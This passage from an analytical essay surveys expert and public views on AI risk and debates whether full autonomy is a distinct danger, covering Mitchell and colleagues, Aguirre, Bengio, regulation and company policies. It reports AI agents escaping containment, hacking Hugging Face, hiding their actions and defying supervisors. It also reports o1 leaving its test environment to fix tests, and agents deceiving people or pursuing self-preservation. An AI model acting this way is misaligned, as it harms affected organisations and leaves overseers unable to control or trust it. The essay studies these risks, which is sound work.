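| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |

The experts were as worried as the public about bias and inaccurate information, which they have probably seen in their own work. The two groups differed much more on jobs and major harm. Among experts, 46% considered major harm unlikely, compared with 18% of the public.

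Pew found that 40% of the public expected AI to be able to think on its own within 20 years, while 48% of experts thought this unlikely. This was Pew's closest question to autonomy, but "thinking on its own" sounds more like having a mind than like working unsupervised. Driving is a better test of views on autonomy. In *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025), McClain and colleagues report that 51% of experts thought AI would drive people around better than human drivers do, compared with 19% of the public.

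People who have built a career in AI have reasons to like it, and 76% of the experts expected it to benefit them personally. Most of the experts were also men, and men were more positive than women among both experts and the public. Among experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. The overall figure was 56%, which implies that only about a quarter of those who answered were women. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50%, still far above the public's 17%.

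Experts' views also vary by employer. McClain and colleagues found that 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The two groups were much closer on AI's effect on the country, with 55% of university experts and 63% of company experts positive about it.

### Seventy-one statements about AI's future

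Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, asked about autonomy in far more detail. They surveyed 1,100 members of a German panel and 119 academic AI experts, of whom 77 lived in Germany and 10 in the Netherlands. About half of the 119 described themselves as having basic knowledge or being well informed, rather than as experts.

Each person rated 15 statements, picked at random from 71, about what AI might do or be in ten years. They rated how likely each statement was to come true, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from -100 to +100.

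| In ten years, AI... | Risk, experts | Risk, public | Likelihood, experts | Likelihood, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drives cars independently | -11 | 36 | 60 | 69 |
| flies aircraft autonomously | -13 | 37 | 45 | 25 |
| is ahead of humans in its abilities | 10 | 43 | 25 | 30 |
| is more intelligent than humans | 16 | 49 | -6 | 18 |
| makes independent decisions that affect our lives | 50 | 53 | 57 | 34 |
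| can no longer be controlled by humans | 44 | 57 | -24 | 18 |
| destroys humanity | 31 | 42 | -76 | -20 |
| is misused by criminals | 78 | 68 | 91 | 68 |

The experts did not treat autonomy as dangerous in itself. They gave self-driving cars and self-flying aircraft an average risk rating of -12, compared with 47 for the two statements about independent decisions and loss of control. The public saw much less difference between the vehicles and the two statements, giving them average ratings of 37 and 55.

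The experts also distinguished more than the public did between a very capable AI and an uncontrolled one. Their average risk for the two statements about superior ability or intelligence was 13, which is 34 points below their average for independent decisions and loss of control. For the public, the difference was 9 points. The statements about ability and intelligence say little about generality, but this comparison is the closest the survey comes to separating a powerful AI from an autonomous one.

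Each participant rated 15 statements, so each statement was rated by only about 25 experts, compared with about 230 members of the public. If individual ratings typically varied by about 60 points, as the published figures suggest, an expert average has a margin of error of around 24 points. The 13-point gap between experts and the public on uncontrollable AI could therefore easily be due to chance, but the gap of nearly 50 points on cars and aircraft is too large for that.

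The experts and the public both gave misuse by criminals the highest risk rating of all 71 statements, much higher than the destruction of humanity received. As with YouGov's questions about concern, these ratings probably also reflect how likely people thought each outcome was. This makes the two groups' ratings harder to compare, because the experts considered both extinction and loss of control much less likely than the public did.

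Brauner and colleagues also estimated how much perceived risk and benefit count towards a person's overall verdict on AI:

- Experts: verdict = constant - 0.20 × risk + 0.62 × benefit
- Public: verdict = constant - 0.36 × risk + 0.70 × benefit

If two experts saw the same benefit in AI but one rated its risk 50 points higher, we would expect that expert's verdict on AI to be about 10 points lower. For two members of the German public, the difference would be 18 points. The public saw more risk than the experts did, and risk also affected its verdict more. Experts may think they can manage risks they understand, but the survey didn't test this.

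### Tools or agents

The averages hide a lot of disagreement among specialists. Field (2025) tried to explain this disagreement in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.

Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and about 10% replied. Of the 111 participants, roughly two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme in Cambridge, where Field was also a fellow.

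Participants first said how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety. They then rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale of 1 to 5, read a short article, and rated the statements again. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, a much higher standard than roughly matching human performance. The table shows the ratings participants gave before reading the article.

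| Statement, shortened | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters | 57% | 4.3 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
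| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

Field concludes that experts hold one of two worldviews. Some see AI as a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can switch off, and they consider warnings of catastrophe overstated. Others see AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself, so they think researchers should be concerned.

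The data show that these beliefs tend to go together, but "two worldviews" is too strong. Field looked at correlations between statements and did not sort the participants into groups. Most of the correlations published in full are only around 0.2 to 0.3. Since 43% of participants agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% must have agreed with both statements and so held part of each worldview.

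The labels also combine the questions of whether AI will have its own goals and whether people will be able to control it. Safety researchers and academics differed less on the first. Their averages were about half a typical spread apart on whether AIs will be tools without goals and a third of a spread apart on self-preservation, but 1.2 spreads apart on whether we can always turn AI off. They were also a full spread apart on whether AGI is too far away to worry about. So these groups seem to disagree more about control and timing than about whether AI will be an agent.

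This comparison almost certainly includes only 7 safety researchers and 14 people from industry, because every average before rounding is a multiple of one-seventh for the first group and one-fourteenth for the second. Even with so few people, the gap between safety researchers and academics on turning AI off is too large to be chance. The gaps between the industry and academic averages are all too small to show how engineers differ from academics.

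The groups also disagreed about when to build AGI. Three-quarters of the safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon", while 36% of the industry group (probably five people) wanted to build more powerful systems as fast as possible. In the Future of Life Institute's much larger American survey, about half of respondents working in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development.

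### Familiarity with safety research

Many of Field's participants knew little about AI safety. About a third had at most heard of the alignment problem, the challenge of getting AI systems to reliably pursue human aims. And 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal will tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying switched on, because they help with the goal. According to the paper's abstract, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

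People who knew AI safety concepts were somewhat more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Of those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the others.

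Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they haven't encountered the arguments. This is possible, but the evidence is weak. The strongest of the 15 correlations between familiarity and belief is -0.30, between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking we can always turn AI off. Judging from the p-values in the appendix, about 80 people answered these questions, so only about four of the 15 correlations are large enough to be statistically detectable. Knowing about the alignment problem, the most basic of the ideas, was almost uncorrelated with concern.

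The seven safety researchers may account for much of the pattern, since they know the ideas and are worried. If they were about 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence than everyone else, that difference alone would produce a correlation of about -0.14, nearly half the size of the strongest one. Concern could also lead to familiarity, because people who worry about AI have a reason to read about it.

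Field tested this more directly with a reading experiment. Participants read one of four texts, chosen at random. Three warned about advanced technology, including an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI misuse. Concern rose slightly, with no clear difference between the texts. With around 20 people per text, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, and people learn little about a field from a few minutes of reading. Still, the result does not support the idea that hearing the arguments is enough to persuade sceptics.

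### Estimates of catastrophe

Machine learning researchers used to be more dismissive. *What do ML researchers think you are wrong about?* (Grace, 2017) reports that most of 118 researchers attributed people's concerns about AI largely to misunderstandings. In Grace's reading of their comments, people mainly misunderstood how far away general AI was, given that nobody knew how to build it. The researchers' objection was therefore mostly about generality. Years later, 42% of Field's participants still gave a similar answer.

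In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked some of them for the probability that AI advances will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The typical researcher thought catastrophe unlikely, but a large minority thought it a serious possibility. For the mean to reach 16.2%, the half who gave the highest answers must have averaged at least 27%.

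*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of the researchers surveyed gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The survey asked the question in several ways, which probably explains the range. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that experts' forecasts vary a good deal with the wording, so wording affects surveys of specialists as well as polls of the public. Experts' forecasts also change quickly. In 2022, the median researcher gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2060, and a year later that date had moved up to 2047.

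The 2023 survey is old by the standards of AI, but in November 2026 *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* still used it as the benchmark for researchers' views. Newer studies have mostly surveyed narrower groups, and answers depend heavily on who is asked. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked the audience a slightly altered version of the 2023 question, and the average answer was 50.5%.

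*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments took no extra precautions.

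The average was 21% for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, which the study defined as people using AI to do harm, and about 17% for misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals people didn't intend. The highest average, 21.5%, was for AI with "dangerous capabilities" such as deception or copying itself, which could cause harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. The intervals around the two highest averages are about 10 points wide, so their order means little.

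These numbers are estimates of catastrophe, not extinction. A million deaths counted as a catastrophe, but so did $100 billion in losses, which one very bad cyberattack might cause. The experts had chosen to specialise in AI risk, and each rated only the risks they knew about. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more worried than other AI experts, and that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do.

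When the same experts picked their three greatest concerns, weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%. American adults, German adults and German academics also put misuse first. But the experts gave similar estimates for misuse and misalignment, while many more Americans in Quinnipiac's September poll chose misuse than autonomous agents. Experts may worry relatively more than the public about AI acting by itself, but the questions differ too much to tell.

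### Whether specialists separate autonomy from generality

None of these surveys asked engineers whether autonomous AI and general AI should be treated as separate dangers. One of Field's participants came closest to answering this, writing that intelligence and autonomy are "orthogonal", meaning that a system can have either without the other, and that current language models have broad understanding but no motivations of their own. This is one person's view, but it is consistent with the engineering scales that grade the two separately.

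Specialists who list the dangers of AI don't usually sort them into "general AI" and "autonomous AI". The 24 risks in the study by Saeri and colleagues include neither. The list separates harm by people who misuse AI, harm by AI systems that fail or pursue the wrong goals, and slower social damage such as unemployment. An autonomous agent could be involved in any of these.

Interviews suggest that many researchers worry about AI that is both highly capable and autonomous. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Many expected AI to progress from speeding up programmers' work to doing parts of research projects, and then to running whole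 projects without people.

Most said they were concerned because AI that can improve AI would speed up every other danger. Many also feared that laws and institutions would not keep up. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to such systems, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Field and colleagues report that some academics risk being thought cranks if they raise the subject, and that sceptics accuse the companies of exaggerating to please investors. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the 20 out of 25 is weak evidence of how common the worry is among researchers in general.

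An AI that automates AI research wouldn't have to be very general. It could be excellent at programming and experiments but poor at law or medicine, and these researchers would still have reason to fear it if it could build its successors without anyone's approval. A pollster could miss that worry by asking only about "AGI", or by asking about "autonomous AI" if respondents took the term to mean driverless cars.

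## Whether full autonomy is a sound category of risk

Full autonomy is a useful category of risk only if fully autonomous systems are more dangerous than others for some shared reason, and if people can identify those systems. Engineers can say when a machine is fully autonomous at a given task, but that is not enough to make the category useful.

### The case for stopping short

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, make a direct case for the category. Set out in steps, their argument has five premises:

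1. An AI agent's autonomy is control that people have given up to it.
2. The more control people give up, the greater the risk to people.
3. Some of the possible harms, such as deaths, cannot be undone.
4. A fully autonomous agent could override human control, while a semi-autonomous one leaves people with some.
5. Full autonomy has no clear benefit to set against this.

They conclude that developers should not take the last step.

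"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" sorts agents into five levels by how much of a program the AI model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second level, the model chooses between branches of the program. At the third, it picks tools, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. The paper defines a "fully autonomous" agent as one that can do this "beyond predefined constraints".

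To support premise 2, Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research, product marketing, industry surveys and news stories, and considered how autonomy affects 14 values. They marked nine, including privacy, safety and security, as values for which risk rises with autonomy. For the other five, such as efficiency, greater autonomy can bring benefits as well as risks. Humanlikeness may not belong among the nine, because Mitchell and colleagues also write that agents at every level of autonomy carry its risk.

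The review didn't measure harm, so it gives reasons to expect that risk rises with autonomy but doesn't estimate by how much. Premise 2 also doesn't distinguish the last step from earlier ones. If risk rose by the same amount at every level, there would be as much reason to stop at the third level as at the fourth. The paper's security argument offers a reason to treat the last step differently. At the first four levels, developers control what code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes and runs its own code can cause breaches that nobody foresaw.

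Their historical example is from 1980, when American computers wrongly indicated that over 2,000 Soviet missiles were on the way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the mistake. The example illustrates premise 3 well, since nobody could have called back a missile launched in reply. It isn't a case of an autonomous system going wrong, because the computers were narrow systems that only reported what they had detected.

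Whether harm can be undone depends more on the action than on the agent. A coding agent can do little permanent damage in a private copy of an online shop, but it can do a great deal if it can delete the shop's real customer records. This would justify requiring approval for certain actions at every level of autonomy, whether or not the top level is also banned.

### Adding generality

In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre argues that the main danger is AI that combines high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. People combine all three, which is why current software can't simply take their place. An AI that did the same could replace individual workers and eventually whole companies or governments. Aguirre calls systems that avoid this combination "Tool AI" and thinks they could provide almost everything people want from AGI.

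Aguirre therefore proposes strict liability for developers of systems with all three properties, so they would have to pay for harm even if they had taken care. Developers of more limited systems could qualify for protection from this liability. Aguirre also wants hard caps on the computing power that companies use to train and run AI. Computing power is easier to measure than autonomy, but it is at best a rough guide to capability and generality, and it doesn't indicate whether anyone is supervising a system.

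Mitchell and colleagues respond to the view that AGI would by nature be fully autonomous by arguing that people should always keep some control over AGI if anyone builds it. They could therefore accept a very general AI under supervision. Aguirre might too, but only as a tool and with strict oversight. The two positions differ more on an unsupervised narrow system that writes and runs its own code. Mitchell and colleagues would ban it, while Aguirre considers systems without generality much less of a problem.

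Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, go further and propose an AI that doesn't act at all. They cite experiments in which AI agents deceived people or pursued goals nobody had specified, such as self-preservation. Their alternative, "Scientist AI", would explain observations and answer questions, stating how uncertain it was.

Scientist AI could also serve as a guardrail for other people's agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action would cause harm, and the surrounding software would block the action if the chance was too high. The limit would have to be very low for an agent that acts often. If an agent took 1,000 actions a day, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful action on any given day would be 63%.

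### One model, run in two ways

Premise 1 describes autonomy as control that people give to an agent, but they can take that control back without changing the model. This makes a ban on *developing* fully autonomous agents awkward. Mitchell and colleagues' sample code for such an agent consists of two commands, one to create code and one to run it, which anyone with a capable model could write.

Their definition also depends on the deployment. The coding agent that works on a private copy of a website writes and runs code for hours, which puts it at their top level. But if the copy is properly sealed off, the agent isn't acting "beyond predefined constraints", so it isn't fully autonomous by their wording, though a programmer could make it so by changing a setting.

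One reply is that laws often regulate how people use something, as speed limits regulate how people drive. In addition, Mitchell and colleagues are writing about agents, which combine a model with the code and permissions around it, so a rule for deployments would fit their argument quite well.

Another reply is that part of autonomy belongs to the model. A weak model left alone for six hours will probably get stuck in the first ten minutes, so permission to work unsupervised only matters once a model is good enough to use it. In Bradshaw and colleagues' terms for robots, self-sufficiency comes largely from the model and self-directedness from the deployment. The objection therefore seems stronger against a ban on development than against the category itself. Inspectors would have to check the permissions as well as the model, and check again whenever someone changed them.

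### Harm without autonomy

A criminal who asks a chatbot for instructions and follows them has not given it any control. Premise 2 can still be true, because Mitchell and colleagues say that autonomy adds risk, not that all risk comes from autonomy. They also describe how autonomy can make misuse worse. An outsider might hijack somebody's agent to get confidential information, then use that information to damage the owner's finances and find new targets.

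Misuse is a bigger difficulty for people who offer AI without autonomy as the safe alternative. Aguirre warns that AGI would spread the ability to create new weapons, but a highly capable AI that only gave advice could spread much of the same knowledge. Aguirre answers that people can govern the risks of Tool AI, like those of other powerful technologies. That may be right, but it would require rules about who can ask what, which have little to do with autonomy. A Scientist AI that answered questions about viruses would need the same kind of rules. More Americans rank misuse first than rank autonomous agents first, so a safety policy that restricted only autonomy would leave a large gap.

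*AGI isn't just a technology* argues that there is a "huge difference" between something that decides and plans to kill you and something that kills you by accident or misuse. If so, AI that plans harm may deserve its own category even if misuse kills more people, because such AI could respond to attempts to stop it. But this argument is about goals and planning rather than supervision. A machine can act without human approval and still plan nothing, as a pacemaker does with each pulse.

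### Approval that checks nothing

Premise 4 relies on people having real control over semi-autonomous agents. A person who clicks "yes" to every request has very little. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, each step has a 1% chance of a harmful error, and a person reviews every step and catches a share *c* of the errors. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.01 × (1 − *c*))^50

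| Share of errors the reviewer catches | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| 5% | 38% |
| 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 5% |

The numbers are invented, but with any similar numbers, having an inattentive reviewer is much closer to having no reviewer than to having a careful one. A rule based only on whether a person approves each step would treat the 5% reviewer and the 90% reviewer the same.

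Mitchell and colleagues partly accept this. They say the risks of a semi-autonomous system depend on how humans are involved, and that people are more likely to trust a system wrongly if it is right most of the time. So as agents improve, they should make fewer errors, but their reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of those errors. Whether the overall risk falls depends on which changes faster.

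Designers could improve the supervision. In 1980, people had a second warning system to compare with the first, whereas someone approving an agent's command may see little more than the command and the agent's own explanation of it. Designers could have the agent ask for approval only for actions that are hard to undo, and could give the reviewer information from a separate source. Even so, whether a system counts as semi-autonomous or fully autonomous would depend partly on how much attention the reviewer was paying, and an inspector can't tell that from the software.

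### Whether tools stay tools

The debate over premise 5, that full autonomy has no clear benefit, predates today's agents. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with dangers from AI, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the example of Google Maps, which plans routes far better than a person but leaves the person to decide whether to follow them. Karnofsky thought a general AI could work the same way, and that this "ought to be our default picture" of it.

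*Tools versus agents* quotes Karnofsky's definitions of tool AI and agent AI. Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim. A tool then reports the action, its likely results and the alternatives, while an agent carries the action out. If someone asked a tool how to prevent human suffering, it might list killing everyone alongside curing all diseases, and the user could choose the second plan. This works as long as the user can understand the plans, but a short summary of a plan with ten thousand steps could leave out something terrible.

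Gwern's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents will outcompete tools for two reasons. Agents are worth more money because they don't have to wait for a person to carry out each action. They will also become more intelligent, because a system that acts can learn from the results and choose what to learn from next. If Gwern is right, premise 5 is false, and a company that keeps people in the loop will lose business to one that doesn't.

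*Tools want to become agents* adds an argument that doesn't depend on competition. Someone who asks an AI tool for the best plan wants it to make good use of every available resource, and one of the most useful resources is the AI itself. A tool that worked perfectly might therefore recommend that its owner let it act, even if it had no desire for freedom.

Karnofsky and Gwern both seem to have been partly right. The first general AI that most people used was a chatbot, which is a tool in Karnofsky's sense, and it got much of its ability from learning to predict text rather than from acting. Developers then turned the same models into agents. If Anyone Builds It, in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, says that companies did so because their users wanted it, and that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent anyway. One example it gives is OpenAI's o1 model, which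 escaped its test environment to fix broken tests. Testers had already given o1 a task, though, so this shows an agent doing more than people expected, not a tool turning itself into an agent.

Mitchell and colleagues write in their review that agents with more autonomy can help people more, and that robots can save lives by handling bombs or poisons. Premise 5 is therefore plausible only for the step from their fourth level of autonomy to their fifth. Even for that step it looks doubtful, because a coding agent is useful mostly because it can write and run new code. Perhaps an agent that does this within firm limits would provide nearly all of the benefit.

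Usefulness doesn't settle whether something should be legal. Lorry drivers could deliver more if they drove without resting, but the law still makes them rest. Gwern's argument does show that a ban would be expensive to obey, and that each company would gain by breaking it while its competitors complied.

### Three cases

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by about 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within the hour. The two American market regulators traced much of this "flash crash" to a program that was selling about $4.1 billion of share futures for an investment fund. Someone had set it to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. A British trader may also have contributed, since he later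 pleaded guilty to manipulating the same market that day.

The selling program was so narrow that many people wouldn't call it AI, and nobody approved its individual sales. Its speed made the lack of supervision dangerous, because people had only minutes to work out what was happening. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading did more to stop the fall than any person did. The exchanges later undid some of the harm by cancelling the most extreme share trades.

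In a very different case, a soldier blew up a rented truck outside a hotel in Las Vegas on 1 January 2025, injuring seven people. Police said he had used ChatGPT while planning the attack. ChatGPT is highly general, but it only answered questions, and the soldier made every decision. OpenAI said the answers contained information already available on the internet, so the chatbot may have made little difference. If it did help, it did so by supplying knowledge, and requiring human approval would have achieved nothing.

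The third case involved systems that were both general and autonomous. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, where Mitchell and all three co-authors worked when they wrote their paper. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that over a thousand agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company to find answers for their assignment. The agents tried to hide their actions and acknowledged to one another that they were going against their supervisors' instructions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scoring worked rather than to steal the answers.

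The break-in is the best evidence that full autonomy is a sound category of risk. People had given the agents their assignment, so the agents didn't need goals of their own in the lay sense to do damage. They also took more freedom than anyone had given them, which weakens the objection that autonomy is only a matter of permissions. Their generality probably mattered less than their skill with computers, though a program that could only solve the exercise could not have left it.

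| Case | General | Autonomous | "Fully autonomous" in Mitchell and colleagues' sense | All three of Aguirre's properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash | No | Yes | No, since the program wrote no code | No |
| Las Vegas attack | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hugging Face break-in | Yes | Yes | Yes, once the agents had escaped | Perhaps, depending on how much intelligence Aguirre requires |

The words "once the agents had escaped" point to a practical problem with banning full autonomy. When the exercise began, OpenAI presumably believed that its agents were inside firm limits, which would have made them semi-autonomous by Mitchell and colleagues' definition, and therefore legal. An inspector who read the plans beforehand might well have agreed. A ban would depend heavily on new methods of verifying that agents stay within their limits, which Mitchell and colleagues do call for.

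### The properties in law

The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system partly as one that operates with "varying levels of autonomy". This phrase mainly helps to separate AI from ordinary software, though it sounds like a scale of danger. A spam filter and an agent that runs a company's computers both have some independence from people, so both can meet the definition.

The Act has a separate test of generality for models. A model counts as general-purpose if it shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however a company releases it. Because this test applies to the model, it avoids the problem that the same model can run with or without supervision. Stricter duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which depends mainly on capability. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough if its training took more than 10^25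 arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate models itself, and may consider their level of autonomy and access to tools, among other factors.

For particular uses, such as hiring and credit, the stakes matter most. The Act lists these uses as high-risk whether the AI advises or decides, with some exceptions for minor roles. Autonomy then affects how much human oversight a system needs. The Act also requires providers to help the people overseeing a high-risk system stay aware that they may rely on it too much. This requirement addresses empty approval more directly than a ban on full autonomy would.

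Providers of the most capable general-purpose models also have to report serious incidents. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a site that hosts software packages, perhaps partly because the scope of the duty is uncertain. Whether an incident counts depends on the harm done, so an agent's escape from its limits might not count if it caused no serious damage.

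In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the plan, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first half of this definition combines capability with generality and doesn't mention supervision. It would also cover AI that only equals people, which most writers call AGI.

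The summary's definition includes AI that someone could "easily" modify to have such capabilities. Like the EU's test for general-purpose models, it doesn't depend on how a company is running a system, so a company couldn't escape the ban simply by having a person approve the system's actions.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that, beyond superintelligence itself, the bill would make it illegal to develop, own, fund or deploy a system with any one of six "precursor" traits. These include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives three others: deceiving humans, modifying its own functions, and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

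These traits are mostly single abilities, and a narrow system could have several of them. Helping to design a weapon is a misuse risk and requires no autonomy. Deceiving humans doesn't require generality, and taken literally, it could include a program bluffing at poker. Self-modification comes closest to autonomy, but a program could modify its own functions with a person approving every change.

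Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would outlaw AI already in use, quoting the sponsors' own statements that today's models can hack into computers and automate research. The criticism is fair, since the bill claims to target a future danger, though the sponsors might reply that the precursors are already dangerous enough. The phrase "greatly accelerate" is also vague. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Reason considers it debatable whether a doubling would count as great acceleration.

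### The properties in company policies

AI companies' safety policies set thresholds at which the companies promise to take stronger precautions, and these thresholds have also shifted towards specific abilities. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, had "model autonomy" as one of its four main categories of risk. The April 2025 version replaced it with "AI self-improvement" and moved long-range autonomy and a system's ability to copy itself and survive unaided to a list of subjects for further research.

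OpenAI's 2025 threshold for "high" self-improvement was an AI as useful to each of its researchers as a very good mid-career engineering assistant. An assistant needn't work alone, so that level depends mostly on capability. The "critical" level includes fully automated AI research, which does require autonomy, but only for one kind of job.

Anthropic's policy in 2025 similarly had one threshold for AI that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and a higher one for AI that dramatically sped up progress. Anthropic said in a November 2026 securities filing that it had met its current threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in existing ones. A company can reach such a threshold even if people approve every experiment, as long as the research goes fast enough.
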